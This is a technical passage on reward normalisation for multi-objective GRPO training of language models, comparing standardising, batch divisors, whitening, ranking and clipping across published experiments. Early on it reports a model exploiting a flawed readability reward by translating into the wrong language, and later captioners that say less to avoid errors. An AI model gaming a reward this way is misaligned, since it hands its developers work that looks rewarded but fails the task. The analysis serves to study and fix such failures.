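MO-GRPO had the highest win rate each time. Qwen's win rate is hard to interpret because BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Either the judge's choices reflected improvements that neither reward measures, or they depended on something else. Llama's result is easier to trust because translating into the wrong language is an obvious failure.

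A further experiment tested whether the reward itself was at fault. In English-to-Chinese translation with another readability score, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. Win rates rose from 33.2% to 71.5% with GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% with MO-GRPO, so repairing the reward closed most of the gap between the two methods. Standardisation alone had limited how far the model could exploit the faulty readability score, but adding the penalty to GRPO reduced wrong-language output further.

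The problem was also less severe in some larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved Japanese readability without lowering BLEURT. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BLEURT fell from 0.59 to 0.57 under GRPO and rose to 0.62 under MO-GRPO.

A final experiment combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but it also happens when two standardised terms nearly cancel. Their sum has a variance of $2 + 2\rho$, which approaches zero as the correlation $\rho$ approaches −1, and the model then learns very little from either.

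### Collapsed advantages and GDPO

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for standardising each term, which is that standardising the total can hide how many rewards a response earned. They consider two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, with $G-1$ as the denominator in the standard deviation. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards. GDPO, before its batch step, gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

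In this example the two methods rank the responses the same way and differ only in the strength of the update. GRPO without the division also gives the cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. With more responses, GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages than either alternative. But more distinct sets don't necessarily mean a better signal, since adding random numbers to the reward would also increase their number.

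A second example in the paper is mistaken. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero where GRPO's are zero, but both are zero. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO standardises each reward before adding, which gives 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, and these add up to zero for every response.

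In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues describe the problem as an accurate but wordy response receiving the same score as a short but wrong one. Standardising each term gives the two responses different totals only if the terms have different spreads. If half the group is correct and half is short, both responses still total zero. A designer who always prefers the accurate response has to give accuracy a larger weight.

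### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiment, one reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. Another was either 0 or 1 and measured whether the output had the correct format. Liu and colleagues trained each model five times for 100 steps and averaged the results.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
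|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, and smaller for the larger model. The 0% format compliance is more surprising, because removing a common divisor should not stop the model from following the format if that divisor cannot change the terms' relative influence within a group.

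A likely explanation is that format matters most in groups where correctness does not vary. If four responses are equally wrong and one has the right format, the totals have a standard deviation of 0.43. If two are perfectly right and two completely wrong, it can reach 3. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which brings both groups to 1. Without that division, the first group's advantages have about a seventh of the second's spread, so the many groups in which correctness varies can outweigh groups like the first. A common divisor can therefore change what a model learns from a whole batch by changing how much each group counts. Terms with small ranges are worth monitoring when GRPO's division is removed from a combined reward.

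The mathematics experiment used two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition, after 500 training steps.

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, too long | GRPO: accuracy, too long | GDPO: accuracy, too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| 4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |
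| 7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |

Every untrained model was more accurate on AIME than either trained version. Training made the responses much shorter, which reduced accuracy on these hard problems, though less with GDPO than with GRPO. On all four other mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO. But in the eight comparisons for the two larger models, GDPO had the higher accuracy in three, GRPO in four, and one was a tie.

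The length results are more consistent. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Standardisation probably helps because it gives each remaining violation a large penalty once violations are rare. This would also fit the training curves of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the longest response in each batch kept shrinking with GDPO but grew late in the run with GRPO.

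When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, brought the two methods' pass rates within 0.7 points of each other. With three rewards, GDPO's code had fewer errors, and fewer of its responses were too long.

### Comparisons by other researchers

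*CorrGRPO* compares GRPO, GDPO and its own method on programming with seven reward terms, whose coefficients range from 0.05 for a format check to 0.60 for passing all tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
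| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO is clearly ahead of GRPO on average only at 7 billion parameters, where it solves 15 more problems out of 1,067. This is much weaker support for GDPO than its developers' own experiments provide, although the test here combined seven terms with very unequal coefficients rather than two equally important ones.

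CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 55 of the 228 problems in the test set that matches its training data, while GRPO solved 36. It also outperformed GRPO on average in tool calling with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Since the method does not rebalance terms within a group, any real gain must come from giving some prompts more influence than others. The main comparisons do not include GRPO without the division, which would also avoid enlarging small differences, so they cannot show whether the correlations in the divisor matter. Adding CorrGRPO to GDPO at 7 billion parameters lowered GDPO's average from 48.88% to 48.21%. There was little reason to expect a gain, because the combination changes only the number by which GDPO divides the whole batch.

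GDPO's approach had its largest advantage in a test with LLM judges. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model at Apple to describe images. Judges scored how many statements in a description were correct, how much of a reference description it covered, and how well it was written. The researchers weighted the three scores equally and compared standardising each score with standardising only their sum.

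| Training | Correctness and completeness | Usefulness for answering questions | Preference score | Average length in the preference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| GRPO on the sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Each score standardised | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

GRPO made the model worse than before training. Its descriptions became shorter, which suggests it avoided mistakes by saying less. The same thing happened in a run that standardised each score but did not control length, where description length fell to 81 and the first score to 39.0. So standardising alone did not prevent this failure, and one run per setting is too few to tell how reliably it helps.

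*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. It reports that models trained with GDPO were 2 percentage points more accurate on average, and that GRPO's rewards fell sharply near the end of training in most settings. But for the 7-billion-parameter model with the most thorough preparation before reinforcement learning, the difference was only 0.1 points on each of two benchmarks. The experiments used one random seed and did not separate the effect of standardising from that of GDPO's other features, which the paper leaves to later work.

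### Correlated terms still count unequally

Ichihara and colleagues show that if $K$ standardised terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.58 for three terms. In the worked example, the correlations after standardising are 0.77 for the verifier, 0.97 for the judge and 0.62 for the penalty. The judge now has the largest effective weight because it partly duplicates both other terms.

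Duplicate criteria can distort a reward much more than this. Suppose a designer splits one judge question into three criteria that always agree, and adds one verifier that is uncorrelated with them. After standardising, each of the four terms has a variance of 1. The sum of the three criteria has a variance of 9, so they contribute 90% of the total variance and the verifier 10%. A designer should therefore combine criteria that measure the same thing before standardising, or divide their coefficients by the number of copies.

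Equal variance may also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be unsuitable when one objective matters more than another, such as safety over style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

### A small spread may consist mostly of noise

In the worked example, standardising raises the judge's measured noise from 0.4% to 9% of the total's variance. The second set of ratings shows the effect on individual responses.

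| Response | GRPO, first ratings | GRPO, second ratings | Standardised, first ratings | Standardised, second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong, short) | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 6 (wrong, short) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.52 |
| 7 (correct, long) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

With the second ratings, response 3 is wrong but has twice the advantage of response 7. In GRPO, this reversal is much smaller. Response 6 goes from slightly encouraged to clearly discouraged because the judge rated it one point lower the second time. The apparent improvement from 0.45 to 0.95 therefore depends partly on luck in a single set of ratings.

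Standardising works worst in groups with almost no variation. If seven responses are rated 8 and one is rated 9, the 9 receives a standardised score of 2.65. It would receive the same score if it were a 10, or an 8.1 on a finer scale. Probability-weighted ratings rarely tie, so they produce such tiny differences more often. If four responses score 0.800 and four score 0.801, the standard deviation is 0.0005. The code for MO-GRPO adds 0.0001 to the divisor, but the standardised scores are still about ±0.83. A difference of a thousandth then counts almost as much as the difference between good and bad responses in another group. Averaging repeated ratings before standardising helps when a response's rating varies, but the division still enlarges tiny differences.

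### Rare failures and rare successes

Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the correct format. After standardisation, the one failure gets a format score of −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets a correctness score of 3.87. Unless the designer then applies different coefficients, breaking the format lowers a response's total by as much as solving a very hard problem raises it.

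If only one of 16 responses is correct and it is also the only one with a broken format, standardising the correctness and format scores separately and adding them with equal weight gives every response an advantage of zero. Weighting the raw scores by 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format would have put the correct response 0.9 points ahead. Applying those weights after standardising still favours the correct response.

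The largest possible score in a group of $G$ is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight and 3.87 for 16. This strong response to rare failures is useful for a rule that the model must never break, but it can waste much of the update on a minor matter of style.

### Put a floor under the divisor

The simplest remedy is to stop the divisor from becoming too small:

$$Z_{i,g} = \frac{X_{i,g} - \mu_i}{\max(\sigma_i,\, f_i)}$$

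where $f_i$ is the floor for term $i$. It has to be much larger than the usual $\varepsilon$.

For a judge, the measured noise is a good guide to setting the floor. In the worked example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A floor of 0.05 would be too low, because a group whose ratings differ only through noise would still have a standard deviation of about 1 after rescaling. A floor of 0.1 halves that. It also reduces the judge's standardised spread in the example to 0.71, and the effective weights become 36% for the verifier, 33% for the judge and 31% for the penalty.

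For a pass/fail term, a floor of 0.4 on the divisor leaves the scores unchanged while 20% to 80% of the group passes. With that floor, a single format failure in a group of 16 would receive −2.34 instead of −3.87. A floor of 0.5, the largest spread a pass/fail term can have, would make the divisor constant, so the method would no longer adjust for each group's spread.

The designer must choose a floor for each term, in that term's own units, and choose again if the judge's scale changes. A floor also lowers the influence of a term that is reliable but varies little, so a precise verifier should not automatically get the same treatment as a noisy judge.

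### Choose the sample for the divisor

The other main remedy is to calculate the spread from more responses than one group contains. The code should still subtract each group's own mean, because differences between prompts say nothing about which response to a prompt is better. It can then divide by

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathrm{Var}_b(X_i)}$$

where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $\mathrm{Var}_b$ is the variance within group $b$. Pooling all the scores in the batch would mix in the differences between prompts and make the divisor too large.

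With this batch divisor, one step on the judge's scale has the same value in every group. If the divisor is 0.07, a single 9 among seven 8s receives 1.24 instead of 2.65. A group whose ratings differ by a thousandth has almost no effect. But if the judge gives nearly random ratings to every group, dividing by their typical spread enlarges the noise just as before.

A batch divisor gives rare failures more extreme values. Suppose 1% of responses break the format and each group has 16 responses. The formula above gives a typical within-group spread of about 0.10, so a lone failure in a group receives −9.7. Most groups contain no failure, so the term affects only the few that do. Even a batch divisor therefore needs a floor when a pass/fail term has a very high or very low pass rate.

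A shared divisor is also a problem when batches mix tasks. In Ichihara and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of BLEURT for Llama's translations was 0.047 for speech and 0.093 for social media, so a shared divisor would leave BLEURT with about twice the spread on social media. This is a reason to log the spread by task and possibly keep separate divisors, although the figures cover different source texts and so do not show the spread within each group.

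A running average uses several batches, which makes it suitable for training with few prompts per step. At each step $t$, the code updates

$$v_{i,t} = \beta\,v_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,s_{i,t}^2$$

and divides by $\sqrt{v_{i,t}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the length of the memory. With $\beta = 0.99$, an old value loses half its weight in 69 steps, and with $\beta = 0.9$ in about seven. A long memory gives a steady divisor but reacts late. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the model learned the length limit early, a slow average would have continued to use the large spread from the beginning. The length term's influence would have faded for a while before the divisor caught up and enlarged the remaining violations.

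The designer can avoid all such movement by measuring each term's spread once, on a frozen sample of responses from before training, and keeping that divisor. This fixes the coefficients at $w_i/s_i$, so rewards remain comparable throughout the run and a term loses influence as the model satisfies it. The drawbacks are an extra pass over the data and a divisor that may become outdated. In Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, the spread of the format check across test responses roughly doubled during training with GRPO, so with a frozen divisor the format term's variance would have grown about fourfold.

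In a translation experiment, Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward on an older dataset and froze them throughout training. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led to the readability exploit, and MO-GRPO performed slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. They also warn that frozen statistics can make learning unstable when text domains differ. In their data, Llama's average readability was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media, so subtracting a single frozen mean would give nearly all news translations low scores. Freezing only the divisor and subtracting each group's own mean would avoid that problem, leaving only the smaller differences in spread between domains.

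## Use whitening or ranks when standardising is not enough

Standardising gives every term the same spread, but it still counts what correlated terms have in common more than once. This raised the judge's effective weight to 41% in the worked example. An extreme score also inflates its term's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between all the other responses on that term. Whitening removes the correlation, though it can reverse a term's effect. Converting scores to ranks limits the influence of extreme scores but discards the size of the differences between responses.

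### Two meanings of whitening

In much reinforcement learning code, whitening means subtracting the mean from one list of numbers and dividing by its standard deviation. Code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, often does this to the advantages. *Part I* (2025), an analysis of techniques for training reasoning models, describes two versions of this step. GRPO uses the statistics of one prompt's group, and the REINFORCE++ algorithm uses those of the whole batch. Both versions run after the code has added the terms together, so neither can change the balance between terms within a group.

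In statistics, whitening transforms several variables together so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Let $z$ be the list of a response's standardised scores, $w$ the list of coefficients and $\Sigma$ the matrix of correlations between terms. The whitened total is

$$S = w^\top\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\, z$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the inverse square root of $\Sigma$, so multiplying by it twice is the same as multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$. To apply it, the code finds uncorrelated combinations of the terms (given by the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$), divides each combination by its standard deviation, and converts the result back into one score per term.

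Other matrices also remove the correlation. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses this one, known as ZCA whitening, because it keeps each new score as close as possible to the term it came from. Whitening by principal components produces scores that don't correspond to individual terms, and the Cholesky method gives results that depend on the order of the terms. A coefficient meant for the judge would make little sense with either of these methods.

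### Whiten the verifier and the judge

With two terms, the uncorrelated combinations are their sum, which captures agreement, and their difference, which captures disagreement. At the worked example's correlation of 0.82 between verifier and judge, the variance is 1.82 for agreement and 0.18 for disagreement. Whitening brings both variances to 1 by multiplying agreement by 0.74 and disagreement by 2.33.

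For coefficients $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula that Olaleye and colleagues derive has one part for agreement and one for disagreement:

$$m = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

The weights on the first and second standardised terms are $m+d$ and $m-d$. If the coefficients are equal, $d$ is zero and both weights equal $m$, which is 0.74 in the example. Whitening then only rescales the sum, and dividing by the standard deviation afterwards undoes the rescaling.

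With a coefficient of 1 for the verifier and 0.5 for the judge, the weights are 1.14 and −0.03, so the judge's weight is negative despite its positive coefficient. Among the wrong responses, those rated 8 get a total of −0.66 and those rated 7 get −0.62, so training slightly favours the lower rating. Without whitening, the totals would be −0.58 for those rated 8 and −1.28 for those rated 7.

Olaleye and colleagues prove that the smaller coefficient turns negative exactly when

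$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The correlation limit is 0.80 for coefficients of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 for 1 and 0.3, and 0.20 for 1 and 0.1. Designers usually give low-priority terms small coefficients, which makes a reversal likely. When terms are negatively correlated, whitening never causes a reversal, and it enlarges the small differences in which both terms improve together.

Once there are three terms, equal coefficients no longer prevent whitening from nearly removing one of them. Whitening all three terms of the worked example with coefficients of 1 gives weights of 1.22 for the verifier, 0.07 for the judge and 1.13 for the penalty. The judge's effective weight drops from 41% to 4% because the verifier and the penalty together predict 89% of the variance of its ratings in this group. Halving the judge's coefficient would make its weight −1.17, and training would then strongly discourage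 high ratings.

### When agreement is evidence of quality

Whether this correction makes sense depends on why the terms agree. If the judge's prompt includes the verifier's result, the judge may just repeat it, in which case adding the two scores counts one observation twice. If the judge reaches the same conclusion without seeing that result, the agreement is evidence that the response is good.

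In a simple model of the second case, whitening lowers the sum's correlation with true quality. Suppose each standardised term equals true quality plus an independent error of the same size, and the two terms have a correlation of 0.82. With coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the plain sum has a correlation of 0.94 with true quality, while the whitened sum has a correlation of 0.90, about the same as the verifier alone. The correlation falls because the two terms differ only in their errors, and whitening enlarges that difference.

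Olaleye and colleagues also note that the right treatment depends on what the coefficients mean. If each coefficient sets the value of one point on a raw score, correlation between the terms needs no correction. Whitening is appropriate only if the designer wants the coefficients to apply to what remains of each term after the overlap between terms is removed, which few designers intend when they choose a coefficient of 0.5.

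Merging duplicate criteria works better than whitening them. If the three duplicate judge criteria from the earlier example agreed almost perfectly, whitening would reduce their share of the variance from about 90% to 75%, because they would still count as three separate components. Averaging them into one score and standardising it would reduce their share to 50%.

### Estimate the correlations from many groups

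The correlation of 0.82 comes from eight responses. With the judge's second ratings of the same responses, it falls to 0.41, and the judge's whitened weight, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5, rises from −0.03 to 0.31. The standard formula for normally distributed scores gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.97 for the original correlation, but this is only a rough guide because pass/fail outcomes aren't normally distributed.

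Pooling groups helps, but if 64 groups of eight had the same average correlation, the interval would be about 0.78 to 0.85, which still includes 0.80, the limit at which the judge's weight changes sign. As with effective weights, the code should compute variances and covariances within each group, average them across groups, and then convert the averages into correlations.

Another safeguard is shrinkage, which moves the estimated matrix towards one with no correlations:

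$$\Sigma_\delta = (1-\delta)\,\Sigma + \delta I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. A $\delta$ of 0.5 halves every correlation, so 0.82 becomes 0.41 and the judge's weight returns to 0.31. Shrinkage can therefore prevent a reversal. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\delta$ from the data. When Olaleye and colleagues applied it to two terms, it lowered the largest estimated correlation between them from 0.87 to 0.37 but did not improve the average training reward, which was 0.968 with shrinkage and 0.970 without.

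A whitening matrix estimated from many groups also applies to groups in which every response fails. In those groups, the verifier provides no signal to offset a negative weight on the judge, so that weight trains the model towards lower-rated responses. Code that whitens should therefore log the weights $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ at every step. Olaleye and colleagues suggest setting negative weights to zero, or turning whitening off when the average of a negatively weighted term keeps falling, but they have tested neither.

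### What whitening did in training

Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling for 500 steps, using eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt. Programs computed all the rewards, so the experiments did not include a judge. The model received the secondary rewards only if its accuracy score was above zero, which made the terms strongly correlated. The table compares whitening with GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method of standardising each term.

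| Terms | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, whitened | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| The same plus length | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| The same plus structure | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The training reward is the weighted sum of the raw rewards, averaged over the run. With three and four terms, the whitened runs had a higher training reward in all ten paired comparisons. But their accuracy on new prompts was lower in every row, although the last row's accuracy figures come from only two runs per method.

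The comparison also does not isolate the effect of whitening, because the whitened method standardises over the batch while GDPO standardises within each group. With two terms, a control with batch standardisation and no whitening scored 0.965, against 0.972 for the whitened runs with the same random seeds. Repeated runs differ by about as much. Olaleye and colleagues did not run this control with three or four terms, and they do not recommend their method for improving accuracy on new prompts.

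In a mathematics experiment, whitening made the weight on the format reward negative, as the formula predicts. The coefficients were 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the requested format, and the format reward counted only if the answer was correct. Early in training, nearly all correct answers had the right format, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98, far above the limit of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format.

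The largest advantages therefore went to correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while correctness rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both reached 0.86. A slow running average made the reversal last longer. The code gave each new batch a weight of 1%, so the estimated correlation could not drop below the limit before step 58 unless new batches had negative correlations. By step 50, the format reward had already fallen to 0.28.

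### Rank the terms of the worked example

A rank transform replaces each score with its position in the group, from 1 for the worst to $G$ for the best. Tied scores share the average of their positions. For example, if six responses fail the verifier, each gets 3.5, the average of positions 1 to 6.

| Response | Verifier | Judge | Penalty | Sum of ranks | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, short) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 1.70 |
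| 2 (wrong, slightly long) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 12 | −0.32 |
| 3, 5 and 6 (wrong, short) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 0.21 |
| 4 (wrong, very long) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | −1.59 |
| 7 (correct, long) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.85 |
| 8 (wrong, long) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −1.27 |
| Spread | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.14 | | |

If response 4 runs to 20,000 tokens and loses 8 points, nothing in this table changes, because it was already the longest response. With standardised scores, the same change would shrink the gap between a short response and a 6,000-token one from 1.79 to 0.39.

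The spreads still differ because of ties. Eight distinct scores would have a spread of 2.29, and each tie lowers it. The verifier has only two values, so it has the smallest spread. The effective weights are 27% for the verifier, 43% for the judge and 30% for the penalty, so ranking gives correctness the least influence. A designer who puts correctness first has to multiply the verifier's ranks by a coefficient above 1.

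Ranking amplifies rare outcomes less than standardising does. The gap in rank between a pass and a failure is half the group size whatever the pass rate, so it is 4 in a group of eight even if only one response passes. A pass/fail term therefore loses influence as its outcomes become more uniform. Standardising the ranks afterwards would undo this, because it gives a two-valued term the same result as standardising its raw scores.

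### What ranks keep and discard

Ranks keep only the order of the responses, so any increasing rescaling leaves them unchanged, even a curved one such as squaring positive scores. Standardised scores stay the same only when you multiply the raw scores by a positive number or add a constant. Ranking is therefore useful when a judge's ordering is more trustworthy than the distances between its ratings.

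Ranking also discards the distances between scores when they matter. Ratings of 2, 8 and 9 get the same ranks as ratings of 7, 8 and 9. Ranks don't show whether any response was good, because the best of eight bad answers still gets the top rank of 8. GRPO also removes the general level when it subtracts the group mean, but a designer who wants to skip all-fail groups or require a minimum rating has to apply that rule before ranking.

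Ranking can make small, random differences in ratings large. If seven responses are rated 8 and one is rated 9, the higher rating is worth four ranks, as much as passing the verifier. In the worked example, with the judge's first ratings, response 3, which is wrong, gets 14.5 and response 7, which is correct, gets 17.5. With the judge's second ratings, the two totals are swapped.

Adding ranks across reward terms is the Borda count, a voting method, with the terms as voters and the responses as candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those with deep support. In a combined reward, a wrong response that ranks fairly well on the other terms can outrank a correct one with poor ratings.

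Under this rule, the gap between two responses also depends on which others are in the group. Responses of 5,000 and 6,000 tokens may be one rank apart, but three more responses with lengths between them would widen the gap to four ranks. The designer should also rank the penalty rather than the raw token count, because ranking the count would reward the model for shortening responses that are already within the limit.

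### Evidence on ranked rewards

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the highest score to −2 for the lowest. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$ counted from the best, the advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

The experiments applied rank-based training to models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with a group size of eight. GPT-5 compared their outputs with those of GRPO-trained models at the same training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it preferred the rank-trained version in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarisation and 46% to 59% on chat. The rank-trained runs reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

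Part of this speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, these advantages have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 in GRPO. Choi and colleagues also report that the ranked runs moved away from the starting model faster. Comparing runs after the same number of steps therefore doesn't separate the benefit of ranks from the effect of larger updates.

Each of these runs used a single reward model, whose scores have many decimal places and hardly ever tie. An LLM judge often gives responses the same score, and code that ranks them by sorting would give these tied responses different advantages for no reason. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks prevents this.

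*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) has the judge rank all the responses that passed the verifier in one call, then uses code to convert the ranking into rewards. In the worked example, such a judge would compare only responses 1 and 7, both rated 9. The researchers repeated the scoring four times for 500 prompts with eight responses each. The variance between repetitions was 0.026 when the judge rated each response alone and 0.016 when it ranked them together. The lower variance is an improvement only if the differences between responses did not shrink by as much, because compressing any reward also lowers its variance between repetitions.

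The similarly named *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) subtracts a chosen quantile of the group's rewards instead of the mean, and does not rank them. It is designed for pass/fail rewards. On hard prompts the quantile is 0, so wrong answers get zero advantage and the rare correct ones get a positive advantage. On easy prompts the quantile is 1, so only the remaining wrong answers get a non-zero advantage. Because the method subtracts the same amount from every reward in a group, it cannot change how much each term in a combined reward varies.

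### Clip, squash or stretch the scores

Clipping and squashing limit extreme scores but keep more information about size than ranks do. Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with that limit. Squashing passes scores through a curve that flattens out, such as tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, or a logarithm, which keeps growing but slowly. Stretching maps the lowest score in a group to 0 and the highest to 1. The table shows each method applied to the length penalty $x$ from the worked example.

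| Transformation | Up to 4,000 tokens | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −8 |
| Clip at −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| tanh(x) | 0 | −0.46 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| −log(1 − x) | 0 | −0.41 | −0.69 | −0.92 | −2.20 |
| Stretch, longest response 7,000 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | – |
| Stretch, longest response 20,000 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | – | 0 |

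Clipping is the easiest method to reason about because it leaves ordinary scores unchanged, but it can't separate responses whose scores are beyond the limit. A squashing curve needs scores of a suitable size. For example, applying tanh directly to judge ratings of 7, 8 and 9 gives three results within 0.00001 of 1, leaving almost no difference between them. Subtracting a typical rating first avoids this.

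The most extreme form of squashing is a threshold, which allows only two possible results. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) measures how much ranking accuracy this loses when a reward combines several criteria. In tests with Mistral-7B on one dataset, the original scores ordered 93% of response pairs correctly, while a binary version ordered 74% correctly. The loss was smaller with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 97% to 91%.

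Stretching works well for scores that bunch together, but one extreme response can shift the scores of all the others, as with the group-relative length reward in *Kimi k1.5*. It's better to clip a length term before stretching it.

### Stretching in Robust Rubric Rewards

Yu and colleagues use stretching because some of their verifiers return fractional scores that hardly differ. With a measure of text similarity, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. Their method stretches each criterion within the group before adding the criteria:

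$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The bounds depend on a pass threshold $\tau$ so that the best response does not get full credit when every response fails, as it would under ordinary stretching with $\ell = 0$ and $u = 1$. The lower bound $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score is below $\tau$ and 0.5 otherwise. The upper bound $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above $\tau$ and 0.5 otherwise. If all the scores are equal, every response gets $u$ when the shared score is above $\tau$ and $\ell$ when it is not. The examples use $\tau = 0.5$.

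| Group | Raw scores | Stretched scores |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.78, 1 |
| Mixed | 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0, 0.40, 1 |
| All fail | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0, 0.17, 0.50 |

A gate then sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion has a stretched score below 0.5, or if two or more have scores between 0.5 and 1. Good results on additional criteria therefore cannot make up for failing an essential one.

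Applying the gate to stretched scores gives some odd results. In the mixed group, the response with 0.60 passed the threshold, but stretching lowers its score to 0.40, so the gate sets its reward to zero. If the best response in a group scores 0.99 on each of two essential criteria, a response that scores 0.98 on both also gets zero, because both of its stretched scores are below 1.

The guard also prevents full credit in an all-fail group, but a failing response can still earn a reward. If there is only one essential criterion, the best failing response gets 0.5 and passes the gate, while lower-scoring ones get nothing. If it is the only response of eight with a reward above zero, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. Applying the gate to the raw scores and stretching them only for the sum would correct this and also spare the response with 0.60. The response with 0.98 on two essential criteria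 would still get zero, because the gate allows only one essential criterion to fall between 0.5 and 1.

Yu and colleagues tested the full method on a 30-billion-parameter model for images and text, with groups of eight and 1,000 training steps. They compared it with training on verifiable rewards alone. Before either kind of training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Verifiable rewards only | Robust Rubric Rewards |
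|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

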